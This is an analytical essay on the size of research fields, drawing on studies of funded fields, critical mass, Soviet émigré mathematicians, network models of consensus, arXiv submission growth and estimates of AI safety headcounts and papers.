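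| American geriatrics | One foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012 | Training and research grew faster | The population was ageing, and the specialty already had journals and societies |
| Neoliberal economics | Supported scholars and think tanks for decades | A meeting of 26 people in 1938 led to a dominant school by 1980 | Its policies favoured rich donors, and its rivals stumbled in the 1970s |
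| Environmentalism | Gave new organisations their first money | Membership and laws multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s | Public concern was already rising |
| Cryonics | Kept a small field going | About 250 people frozen since the 1960s | It may not work |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Kept a small field going | Little money or scientific attention | It may not work |

He also covered animal advocacy, which, like environmentalism, relied mostly on many small donors.

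Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. New treatments such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised moral questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Theologians and philosophers began to work on these questions full time at two new institutes. The Hastings Center, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped to fund, had expected a staff of four or five at most, but it grew quickly and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

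When courts, government commissions and medical schools later wanted experts, the bioethicists were already available. Early Kennedy staff wrote the Belmont Report, an influential statement of research ethics, and the textbook that many of the new courses adopted. By 1984, 84 per cent of medical schools required some teaching in the subject.

In Europe, medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists remained secondary. Muehlhauser takes this contrast with the United States from a history by Baker (2013). It suggests that an institute does best where people want answers and no established profession is supplying them. It doesn't show how much the money mattered. Muehlhauser has the impression that American bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the money, but he says this is hard to know.

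The field of law and economics owed much to Henry Manne, a law professor who ran courses of several weeks in economics for other law professors and judges. He also organised fellowships that put economists through law school, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts. One early scholar compared writing papers in such an open subject to "knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat", so even a handful of people would have looked productive.

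The conservative legal movement, to which law and economics partly belonged, offers a more useful comparison because some of its projects failed. Its first law firms for political cases specialised by region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their principles when sticking to them hurt profits. A critical report in 1980 persuaded several foundations to change their approach. Later firms specialised by issue and won important cases at the Supreme Court. Much the same donors got different results from a different design, although the political climate had also changed, and winning cases is different from producing research.

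Muehlhauser thinks that two fields may have held themselves back by courting the public before they had done much technical work, and by disparaging the scientists closest to them. One is cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The other is molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that build objects atom by atom. The scientists they disparaged fought back. According to one cryonicist, specialists in the biology of cold changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Chemists and materials scientists took over the word "nanotechnology", and the American government's programme largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the original field. Both fields thus lost the scientists they could most easily have recruited. But Muehlhauser is very unsure that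 this made a difference, since both may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful.

The weakness of Muehlhauser's study is how he chose his cases. He searched collections of philanthropic success stories, among other sources, and picked fields that resembled AI safety in 2016 and had good written histories. Suppose funders had paid for workshops and fellowships in a hundred young fields, and twenty took off. A study of only those twenty would find workshops and fellowships in every successful field, even though the other eighty had them too and failed. If twenty out of a hundred unfunded fields had also taken off, the funding would have made no difference. His claim that these methods "often work" therefore doesn't give a success rate. Muehlhauser acknowledges the limits of his research, much of which consisted of skimming histories, and he allowed himself less than ten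 hours for the conservative legal movement.

### New researchers or the same ones in a new place?

Established researchers are unlikely to become much more productive when an institute hires them. Yan and Ni matched academics who changed university with similar colleagues who stayed. After the move, the two groups' output differed by less than 1 per cent and the citation impact of their work by 2 to 3 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, almost half of the movers had no suitable match, and few moves between universities resemble joining a new institute full of people in their own speciality.

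Suppose an institute employs twenty people. Without it, fifteen would have worked on the same questions elsewhere, and five would have left the field or never entered it. Suppose also that working together makes them all 5 per cent more productive, a fairly generous guess given the evidence on clusters. The institute then produces as much as 21 ordinary researchers, but it adds only 6 to the field, because 15 would have been there anyway. The five extra people account for 5.25 of the 6, and the higher productivity of the other fifteen accounts for 0.75. The institute adds more if the universities that lost the fifteen replace them with people who would otherwise have left the field.

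By this measure, the Kennedy Institute probably added a lot, since it trained graduate students and gave full-time work to scholars in a subject with hardly any posts. In its early years, CIFAR's gravity programme drew cosmologists to Canada from Princeton, Stanford and Cambridge. Canada clearly gained, but cosmology as a whole gained only if they did better work there or if their old universities replaced them.

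A new institute could estimate whether it is adding researchers to a field or just moving them by keeping a list of the applicants it almost hired. If most of them are still working on the same questions five years later, the institute has mainly moved people who would have stayed in the field anyway. If most have left, its salaries are probably keeping people in the field who would otherwise have left too.

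## Does theoretical work need as many people as experimental work?

Theorists have no instruments to buy and no living strains to maintain, so some of the strongest reasons for gathering researchers in one place hardly apply to them. A common view is that a theorist needs only paper and a few correspondents. Kenna and Berche started from a similar expectation, that a lone experimental physicist would find life very difficult while a pure mathematician might succeed in isolation. If so, a theoretical field could manage with far fewer people than an experimental one.

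### Desks and laboratories

The fairest comparison in the British grades is between applied mathematics, which included some theoretical physics groups, and physics, where most researchers were experimentalists. Kenna and Berche defined critical mass as half the group size at which quality stops rising steeply. It is 6.2 researchers in applied mathematics and 12.7 in physics. The gap is about two and a half times its margin of error, so it is probably not due to chance. In pure mathematics, the critical mass is 2 or less.

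Other subjects spoil the pattern.

| Subject | Where most of the work happens | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Desk | 2 or fewer |
| Agriculture, veterinary and food science | Laboratory or field | 4.9 |
| Economics | Desk | 5.3 |
| Applied mathematics | Desk | 6.2 |
| Philosophy and theology | Desk | 9.5 |
| Biology | Laboratory or field | 10.4 |
| History | Desk | 12.4 |
| Physics | Laboratory | 12.7 |
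| Law | Desk | 15.4 |
| English language and literature | Desk | 15.9 |
| Chemistry | Laboratory | 18.1 |
| Medical sciences | Laboratory or clinic | 20.4 |

Pure mathematics and medicine match the common view, but law and English have higher critical masses than physics, and philosophy's is close to biology's. The low values for agriculture and economics are doubtful, because two lines fit the data for those subjects hardly better than one. Even with those two subjects excluded, a subject's need for equipment does not predict its critical mass.

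The figure for pure mathematics is also less certain than it looks, because no group in the data had fewer than four members. Kenna and Berche inferred the figure from how closely the line for pure mathematics resembles the one for large groups in applied mathematics. *Academic research groups* acknowledges that the critical mass of pure mathematics may be impossible to measure.

A small department can also be part of a large field. A mathematician with three colleagues in the building may exchange letters with dozens of specialists elsewhere and read papers by hundreds.

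### Why theoretical fields connect late

The evidence on whole fields seems to suggest the opposite, that theoretical work needs more people. Bettencourt and Kaiser estimated from the growth of co-author links that string theory became connected at 915 authors and carbon nanotubes, a largely experimental subject, at 157. Taken literally, this means string theory needed almost six times as many people. But the two versions of their analysis give very different figures for string theory, and cosmological inflation, also theoretical, became connected with fewer authors than carbon nanotubes.

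A difference in publishing habits could produce such a gap even if the two kinds of field were equally healthy. Suppose that N authors choose their co-authors at random and write M joint papers with m authors each. Every paper gives each of its m authors m − 1 co-authors, so the average number of co-authors per person is

k = M·m(m − 1)/N.

In a random network, a giant component starts to form when k reaches 1, which happens after

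M = N/[m(m − 1)]

joint papers. A field of 1,000 experimenters who write in groups of five reaches this point after 50 papers. A field of 1,000 theorists who write in pairs needs 500 joint papers. If half of the theorists' papers have a single author, the field will have published 1,000 papers by then, twenty times as many as the experimenters. Real researchers often return to the same partners, so both fields would need more papers than this, but the theorists would still connect later.

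Established theoretical subjects show the same tendency. *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports that the giant component contained 80 to 90 per cent of authors in most of the databases it covers, but a smaller share in high-energy theory and computer science, although neither field was short of researchers. Citron and Way found tree-like networks in two topics that they labelled condensed matter theory, which had 641 and 1,595 papers. Neither topic formed a giant component in the commercial database, which held only 100 and 467 papers on them.

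Density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials, had a tree-like network in the smaller database, with 1,002 papers, and a dense one in the larger, with 8,439. Theorists can evidently form a dense network if they write enough papers. Requiring a viable field to have a giant component would therefore rule out many theoretical fields just because they are young or their researchers prefer to work alone.

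### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

The collapse of the Soviet Union provides a more direct test of how the number of researchers affects a theoretical subject. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied the countries that received emigrant Soviet mathematicians, mainly the United States, where 336 settled among 29,392 active mathematicians.

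From the late 1930s, Soviet mathematicians had published almost entirely in Soviet journals, and the authorities opened their letters to and from foreign colleagues. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet authors wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After 1992, Americans who worked on integral equations therefore faced far more new competitors and possible collaborators than American statisticians did. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared changes in output between those with more and less overlap.

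A perfect correlation with the Soviet mix was associated with 0.13 fewer papers a year than no correlation, or 2.2 fewer over 17 years. The average American published 6.8 papers in that time. Few people overlapped so completely with the Soviet mix. The average correlation among doctoral advisers was only 0.09, so the typical loss was much smaller.

Borjas and Doran also used each person's record up to 1991 to predict how many papers American mathematicians would have written without the influx.

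| Papers a year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most Soviet-like interests (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least Soviet-like interests (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| All | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans together published about 600 fewer papers than predicted. The émigrés made up more than half of the shortfall, and the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from zero. A second estimate, which runs to 2008, puts the total 284 papers a year above the prediction, again within the margin of error. The arrival of several hundred unusually productive people therefore changed who wrote the papers much more than how many were written. But the forecasts are rough, and were wrong by 39 per cent for the Americans whose research interests were least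 like the Soviets', whom the influx should hardly have affected.

Theoretical fields can become crowded even without laboratories, because theorists still need salaries, journal pages and readers. The number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in American departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the first half of the 1990s. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians move into American posts, and all refused. Young mathematicians suffered most, as those with less than ten years' experience and research interests similar to those of Soviet mathematicians became much more likely to stop publishing.

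Soviet mathematicians also brought useful knowledge to the United States. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had asked everyone in America who might know about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. The American mathematical community was one of the largest in the world, but nobody could help until he asked a visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

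But such encounters were too rare to raise the total, since only 2.8 per cent of the Americans ever wrote a paper with an émigré. Among the Americans with the most Soviet-like interests, those who did not write with an émigré saw their output of papers in the most cited 5 per cent fall by about a fifth, while those who did had no loss and no clear gain. The émigrés' co-authors may have been unusually good to begin with, which may explain part of this difference.

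By contrast, the mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union published more when competitors in their subjects left, and less if they lost very distinguished co-authors, as the first section described. Borjas and Doran found the gain even in about forty leading international journals, where the departures freed no space, so it did not come merely from empty pages in Russian journals. Greater access to jobs, students or research money could explain it.

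The evidence from both arrivals and departures indicates that in a large theoretical discipline with a fixed number of posts, an additional person in the same subject is on average a competitor, and the colleagues who help are a few excellent collaborators. A field with only a dozen members may be different, since its members have few competitors for journal space and may not yet have found the one collaborator they need.

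### Knowledge on paper

Evidence from Soviet mathematics suggests that theorists benefit from personal contact, contrary to the common view that they can get what they need from the literature. Western societies and publishers had translated Soviet journals since 1949, yet when the borders opened, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose to 40 per cent above its earlier trend. Americans could now telephone or visit the papers' authors, though some of the increase may also reflect curiosity about a country in the news.

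In *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* (2019), Head, Li and Minondo examined personal ties between mathematicians more systematically. They took 29,404 citations and compared each citing paper with others from the same year and narrow subject that could have cited the same work but did not. For every pair of papers, they checked whether the authors had written together, worked at the same university, shared a doctoral adviser or had any of eleven other connections.

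A tie of average strength raised the odds of a citation by 80 per cent, or by 46 per cent with the strictest controls for topic. Only about 9 in every 100,000 possible citations between papers occur, so an 80 per cent increase raises the number to about 16. Former students cited their advisers' papers at four times the usual odds, and advisers cited their former students' papers at three times.

Personal ties affected citations most for recent papers, little-known papers and papers from another subject, which people are least likely to find on their own. Mathematicians also cited their adviser's adviser at almost three times the usual odds, with no sign that they were cited more in return. Both patterns suggest that personal contacts pass on information about work worth reading, though some of the effect could be loyalty.

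Distance mattered much less. About half of its apparent effect arose because people tend to know those who work nearby. The rest shrank over time, and after 2004 Head and colleagues could no longer detect it, while the effect of personal ties did not weaken. A scattered theoretical field can therefore spread its results well if its members have trained, worked or written together at some point. A field whose members know each other only through their papers is less likely to do so, even with free access to every journal.

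Physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams largely in person, even though the method is done on paper. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, physicists calculate how two electrons repel each other by adding up a series of terms. In the simplest term, the electrons exchange one photon, a particle of light. Later terms involve more photons, and the algebra soon becomes so long that it is easy to omit a piece or count it twice. Richard Feynman drew each possibility as a diagram, with lines for particles and a junction wherever an electron emits or absorbs a photon. Fixed rules turn each line and junction into a factor in the calculation, so a physicist can draw all the diagrams with a given number of junctions and work through them one by one.

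In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* and his book *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser describes how Feynman diagrams spread. When Feynman presented them at a meeting in 1948, none of his listeners saw what they were good for. Freeman Dyson then worked out explicit rules for using them and coached a group of postdocs at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The diagrams spread through a network of personal contacts centred on the Institute. As more physicists took them up, they adapted the drawings and interpreted them in their own ways.

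In 1948 a talk by the method's inventor was not enough to teach it to an able audience, though the postdocs at Princeton, who were able and ambitious, might still have mastered it from Dyson's papers alone. Dyson's contribution needed only a few people in one building for a year or two, who then took jobs elsewhere. As with the phage course, a small group could start spreading the method because a much larger profession was there to take it up.

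### Finding, checking and building on a result

It is hard to say how many people theory needs because different stages of a result need different numbers. In 2013, for example, Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Specialists checked the proof within weeks. Mathematicians then formed an open online collaboration, one of the Polymath projects, and reduced the bound from 70 million to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, reached 600 by a different method, and further joint work lowered it to 246.

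Zhang found the first result alone, although he relied on methods that other number theorists had developed. More people would help most where the obstacle is a missing technique, as it was for Diaconis. Even then, the theorist needs someone who can supply that technique, and a large field only makes it more likely that such a person exists.

Open collaboration does not seem to greatly increase the number of people theoretical work needs. In 2009, Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project on his blog, inviting anyone to help look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics. In a little over five weeks, 27 people posted about 800 mathematical comments and had essentially found a proof, but a handful of them, no larger than an ordinary research group, did most of the work. The open invitation brought together a good team from a very large pool of readers.

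Checking a theoretical paper requires at least one or two people who understand the argument and did not help to write it. A larger field does not reduce each member's share of this work. If everyone writes one paper a year and each paper needs two referees, everyone has two papers to check, whether the field has ten members or a thousand. In a very small field, however, independent referees are hard to find. If two members of a field of five write a paper, and a third supervised one of them, only two impartial readers remain, and they will soon be checking each other's work. Specialists from a neighbouring subject can help if the argument uses methods they know.

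The number of people theoretical work needs depends on the kind of theory. A patient outsider can verify the steps of a mathematical proof, and software can check a proof written in a formal language, including one produced by an AI system. Somebody must still decide whether the formal statement captures the original question. Philosophy usually has no such procedure, and a weak argument may survive until someone who disagrees with it examines it. Like-minded philosophers could therefore need a larger group than mathematicians to check their own work. Another laboratory can check an experimental result by repeating the experiment, even if it doesn't accept the theory behind it.

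Having more people in a field probably helps most with building on results. Suppose that each colleague has a 2 per cent chance of developing a given result further. In a field of five, the chance that at least one of the other four will do so is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent. In a field of fifty it is 63 per cent, and in a field of five hundred it is almost certain. The chance rises smoothly with the size of the field, so there is no threshold for building on results.

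This arithmetic overstates the advantage of large fields because it assumes that everyone can attend to every result. If each person produces one result a year and has time to develop one result by somebody else, the average result gets one follow-up, whatever the size of the field. A larger field can still match results to people better and concentrate its effort on the most promising results. But its members also compete for each other's attention, as American mathematicians did in the 1990s.

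Theorists have an advantage over researchers who keep flies or mice when nobody is available to build on their work. A proof can be stored in a library until somebody has a reason to read it, as the Soviet papers were, while a fly or mouse strain dies if its laboratory closes.

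## Can a field become too large or too closely connected?

As a field grows, its members write more papers, but each still has the same amount of time to read. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that this shortage of attention keeps new ideas from catching on in very large fields.

They give two reasons. The first is that overloaded readers and referees judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors tie their work to those papers and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to them. The second is that new ideas compete for attention. An idea can spread through a whole field if a few readers take it up and pass it on, but when papers arrive quickly, readers turn to other work before that happens.

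### Citations in very large fields

Chu and Evans analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014. Their database sorts papers into 241 subjects, and they measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it per year. In electrical engineering, citations became more concentrated as the subject grew.

| Papers a year | Citations to the most cited 0.1% of papers | To the most cited 1% | To the least cited half |
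|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in large subjects. Chu and Evans compared the order of each year's 50 most cited papers with the next year's. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000.

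In the largest subjects, new papers rarely join the leaders, and those that do usually rise quickly. Among papers from 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1 per cent, the typical paper took nine years to get there in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in one with 100,000. A paper that starts slowly in a very large subject apparently has little chance of catching up.

Age could also explain the pattern, since large subjects are often old ones that settled on their central works long ago. In the supplement to their paper, Chu and Evans controlled for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a correlation only 0.09 higher, about the same as the effect of 15 years. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would therefore add 0.18, little more than a third of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74.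 Some of the remaining effect may be statistical noise, because the leading papers in a small subject have few citations, so a few more can change their ranking.

When a subject was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1 per cent of papers, so a change of generation does not explain the pattern.

Whether any of this slows progress is less clear. The most cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein, yet Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant. A laboratory that cites a standard method may be using it to do something quite new. Chu and Evans also report that the share of papers with a positive disruption index falls from 49 per cent in subjects with 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent in those with 100,000. But longer reference lists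 lower the index whatever a paper contains, so this is weak evidence of slower progress.

New ideas may also spread within specialities much smaller than electrical engineering, but Chu and Evans could not sort papers finely enough to check. A field of five hundred people who each write one paper a year is only half the size of the smaller subjects in these comparisons, so the comparisons give a funder no reason to refuse to pay for ten more researchers.

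### When a leading scientist dies

Even a tiny field can be hard to enter. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. For each recent paper from a dead scientist's laboratory, they used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic, and treated these as a subfield. The average subfield had 76 papers at the time of the death. The study compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive, and left out papers the leading scientists wrote themselves.

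After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, among papers that ended up in the most cited 1 per cent.

The 20.7 per cent fall is consistent with the earlier finding that a star scientist's co-authors publish 5 to 8 per cent less after the star dies. The earlier figure covers all of the co-authors' work, whereas the 20.7 per cent covers only the dead scientist's topics, so some co-authors probably moved to other subjects as well as publishing less. A star can thus greatly help close colleagues while hindering everyone else.

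Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere and were less likely to cite the subfield's own papers.

Few of the dead scientists had the formal power to keep outsiders out of their subfields. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award grants from the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to compete with a famous expert. Papers by outsiders rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists, compared with 4 per cent for the others. The dead scientists' co-authors may have kept outsiders out of some subfields afterwards. Outsiders' papers rose by about 14 per cent where few of these co-authors sat on grant panels, and showed no clear rise where many did.

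The outsiders wrote more on the dead scientist's topics and less on their own, without publishing more in total. Each subfield therefore gained new ideas partly at the expense of others, and it is hard to say whether science as a whole gained.

These results also come from an established discipline with many outsiders to draw on. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a dominant figure may be useful when a field is new, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. Delbrück's phage treaty is an example, although the same restriction might have stifled a mature field.

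### When everyone sees every result

Researchers can also agree too soon without any dominant figure, just by reading each other's results. Zollman (2007) illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers who must choose between two treatments. They know how well the old treatment works, but the new one could be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better, and only trials of the new one provide information about it.

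At the start, the four give the new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better, so only C and D try it. It is better, but by chance both trials go badly. A bad trial has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes's rule each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. They fall to 1.29 (a probability of 0.56) after one bad trial and to 0.86 (a probability of 0.46) after the second.

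| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing only their own trial | After seeing both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 (no trial) | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 (no trial) | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If the four share their results, they all give up on the new treatment and nobody tests it again, so no evidence can correct the mistake. If D sees only one bad trial, D carries on, and later trials will probably show that the treatment works.

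The chance that both trials go badly is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Both go well in 36 per cent of cases. Open communication spreads these good results as quickly as it would bad ones, which persuades even A, whose belief rises to 0.53.

Zollman simulated larger groups of researchers thousands of times. In some groups, everyone saw all the results. In others, the researchers formed a ring, and each saw only their own results and those of their two neighbours. The fully connected groups settled on an answer much sooner, but more often on the wrong one. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people, and those with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower.

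The ring outperforms the fully connected group only when the choice between methods is difficult. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50 per cent and the new one 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the success rates and the group size. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and the paper found no detectable advantage from 52.5 per cent upwards. In groups of a hundred with Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better method and the fully connected group did so 99.1 per cent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

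A large field would thus take far longer to become only slightly more reliable. With success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent, the wrong choice also loses only one success per thousand attempts. The result would be more worrying for research programmes that look equally promising at first and turn out very differently, but the model assumes fixed success rates and so does not cover that case.

The risk is greatest in small groups with little data, which also most need to pool it. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore prefer other remedies, such as a higher standard of evidence or a few stubborn people who keep testing the unpopular option. In a related model whose members often try the option that looks worse, fully connected groups do better than groups connected in a ring. A funder could get much the same benefit by paying one researcher in ten to stay with an approach that the others have dropped.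 Unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, real communities can also reopen a question, as interpretability researchers have recently done with one of their shared assumptions.

Evidence from real communities supports this. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles about how particular drugs and other chemicals affect particular genes with results from a separate programme of large-scale experiments. The experiments confirmed claims from centralised communities less often.

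Readers of the published record would have had little warning, because it contained 60,159 findings that supported the claims and only 4,253 that opposed them. If the same few people wrote several papers, the papers may agree only because they repeat one mistake. Zollman's model describes a different failure, in which a community abandons a good idea. Independent groups protect against both. Centralisation may not cause the errors, however, since communities may gather around a few leaders when a subject is difficult, and difficult subjects produce more errors anyway.

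### Crowding in computer science

Researchers post papers on the free server arXiv without waiting for a journal to review them. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the recent growth to AI tools that speed up research, and announces a temporary limit of two papers a month for each submitter from 1 October 2026, while arXiv improves its moderation. 闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions in the server's artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while those elsewhere had about doubled. There have been complaints about thin papers and "salami" papers, which slice one piece of work into several.

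The limit did not stop submissions from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 in October. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that members of a large collaboration could get round the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors.

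A more basic problem is that most of the growth, at least until 2025, came from new authors. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit for each computer science paper on arXiv equally among its authors. The number of papers then equals the number of authors multiplied by their average output, so growth must come from more authors, higher average output, or both.

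| Computer science on arXiv | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 155,620 | 308,583 |
| Papers per author | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Papers per author among those active in both years | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The number of authors almost doubled, while average output hardly changed. From 2022 to 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, new authors still accounted for 98.9 per cent of the growth.

Boboris instead stresses that each author is submitting more. Both can be right, because authors active in both years raised their output by 41 per cent, but newcomers, who average only a third of a paper, lowered the overall average and hid this increase. Li and colleagues' data also end before the surge of 2026. But if the earlier pattern has continued, the limit affects few people. Each paper has one submitter, so the average author submits about one paper every two years, while the rule allows 24 a year.

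More authors also means more potential referees. Two large machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, now require authors to review other submissions. About three quarters of authors new to computer science on arXiv had already published elsewhere, so many of them should be able to review. But requiring reviews doesn't give researchers more time to read, and computer scientists had twice as many new papers to choose from in 2025 as in 2021.

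## How large is AI alignment research, counting people and AI systems?

The usual estimate for technical AI safety in 2025 is about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-time work as fractions of a full-time job. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100. By comparison, more than 300,000 people wrote computer science papers posted to arXiv in 2025.

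AI safety includes alignment, but it also covers testing models for dangerous abilities, preventing misuse and protecting AI systems from attackers. The estimates do not separate these from alignment.

### Counting staff

The 2025 estimate for technical work is based on a list of 70 organisations. Its compiler found them with web searches and an AI research tool, looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each did technical safety research. About 120 FTEs are at organisations listed under interpretability, 100 under evaluations, 80 under the safety of language models and fewer than ten under agent foundations. The largest group, "miscellaneous", has about 210. Excluding evaluations, security and forecasting leaves between 450 and 500 who might count as alignment researchers, though some of them mainly run training programmes.

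Some of the guesses are rough. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10, but a member of the centre says it has about 18. The list also omits many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside organisations known for it. Later versions of the count have revised earlier years upwards. If 2025 needs a similar correction, the true number was between 900 and 1,200.

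The doubling since 2022 is also uncertain. Growth may have been faster, because the earlier count included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, and the 2025 list has no separate entry for them. But the 2025 list also includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that the earlier count omitted, which makes growth look faster than it was.

Definitions matter even more at the big companies. In March 2026, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the AI companies had 373 safety staff, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The list of organisations has 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI, and 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together. A company's "safety" staff can include people who moderate content or write policy and may never do alignment research.

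There is no comparable headcount for 2026. In April, people who study hiring in the field were still asking for one.

### Counting papers

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. For the counts in the table, a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and separated AI safety papers from those on fairness, factual reliability and general AI research. The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which is the last of the three each year.

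| Year | Papers on AI safety | Safety's share of the total | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026. The conferences became 4.4 times as large, and safety's share of their papers rose 25-fold. About 58 per cent of the safety papers are on alignment, counting interpretability. Most of the others are on adversarial robustness, attempts to make models misbehave, and safeguards.

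From 2022 to 2025, safety papers increased more than fifteenfold while the headcount doubled. Most of the papers came from people outside the headcount, so the almost eightfold rise in papers per researcher is not good evidence of increasing returns. Between 2019 and 2026, papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder grew 30-fold, from 5 to 150, while papers without such a link grew from 4 to 804. The 2026 figures cover only the 954 papers with available full texts.

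Many of these outside authors are probably doctoral students and engineers who also work on other subjects. Ten people who each spend a tenth of their time on safety amount to one FTE, but they could produce several papers. Some of the growth may also come from changes in how researchers publish and label their work. Safety researchers have long published much of their work on blogs and forums, so a move towards conferences would raise the count without any new research. Authors may also describe work on robustness as "safety" more readily now that the subject is fashionable.

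A second count covered fewer institutions but used a broader definition of safety research. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compared large AI companies with leading universities, using the 1,178 papers on risk and reliability (12.5 per cent) in a set of 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The share of AI research that counts as safety therefore depends heavily on whether reliability is included.

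### Hubs and training programmes

The field is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, with about two fifths of the FTEs on the 2025 list, and London, with about a fifth. These shares are approximate because they count all of an organisation's staff at its main office, and several organisations have staff in both places. People from different organisations share offices at Constellation in Berkeley and at the London Initiative for Safe AI. London also has the British government's AI Security Institute, with about 50 technical staff on the list.

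Company researchers do much of their work with outsiders. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the conference papers but led only 42. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led more than any other group, with 48. Such newcomers should gain the most from a hub.

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish a safety research fellowship in 2026, three or four times the field's technical headcount in 2025. MATS reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same proportion of all the 2026 fellows did so, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in a year.

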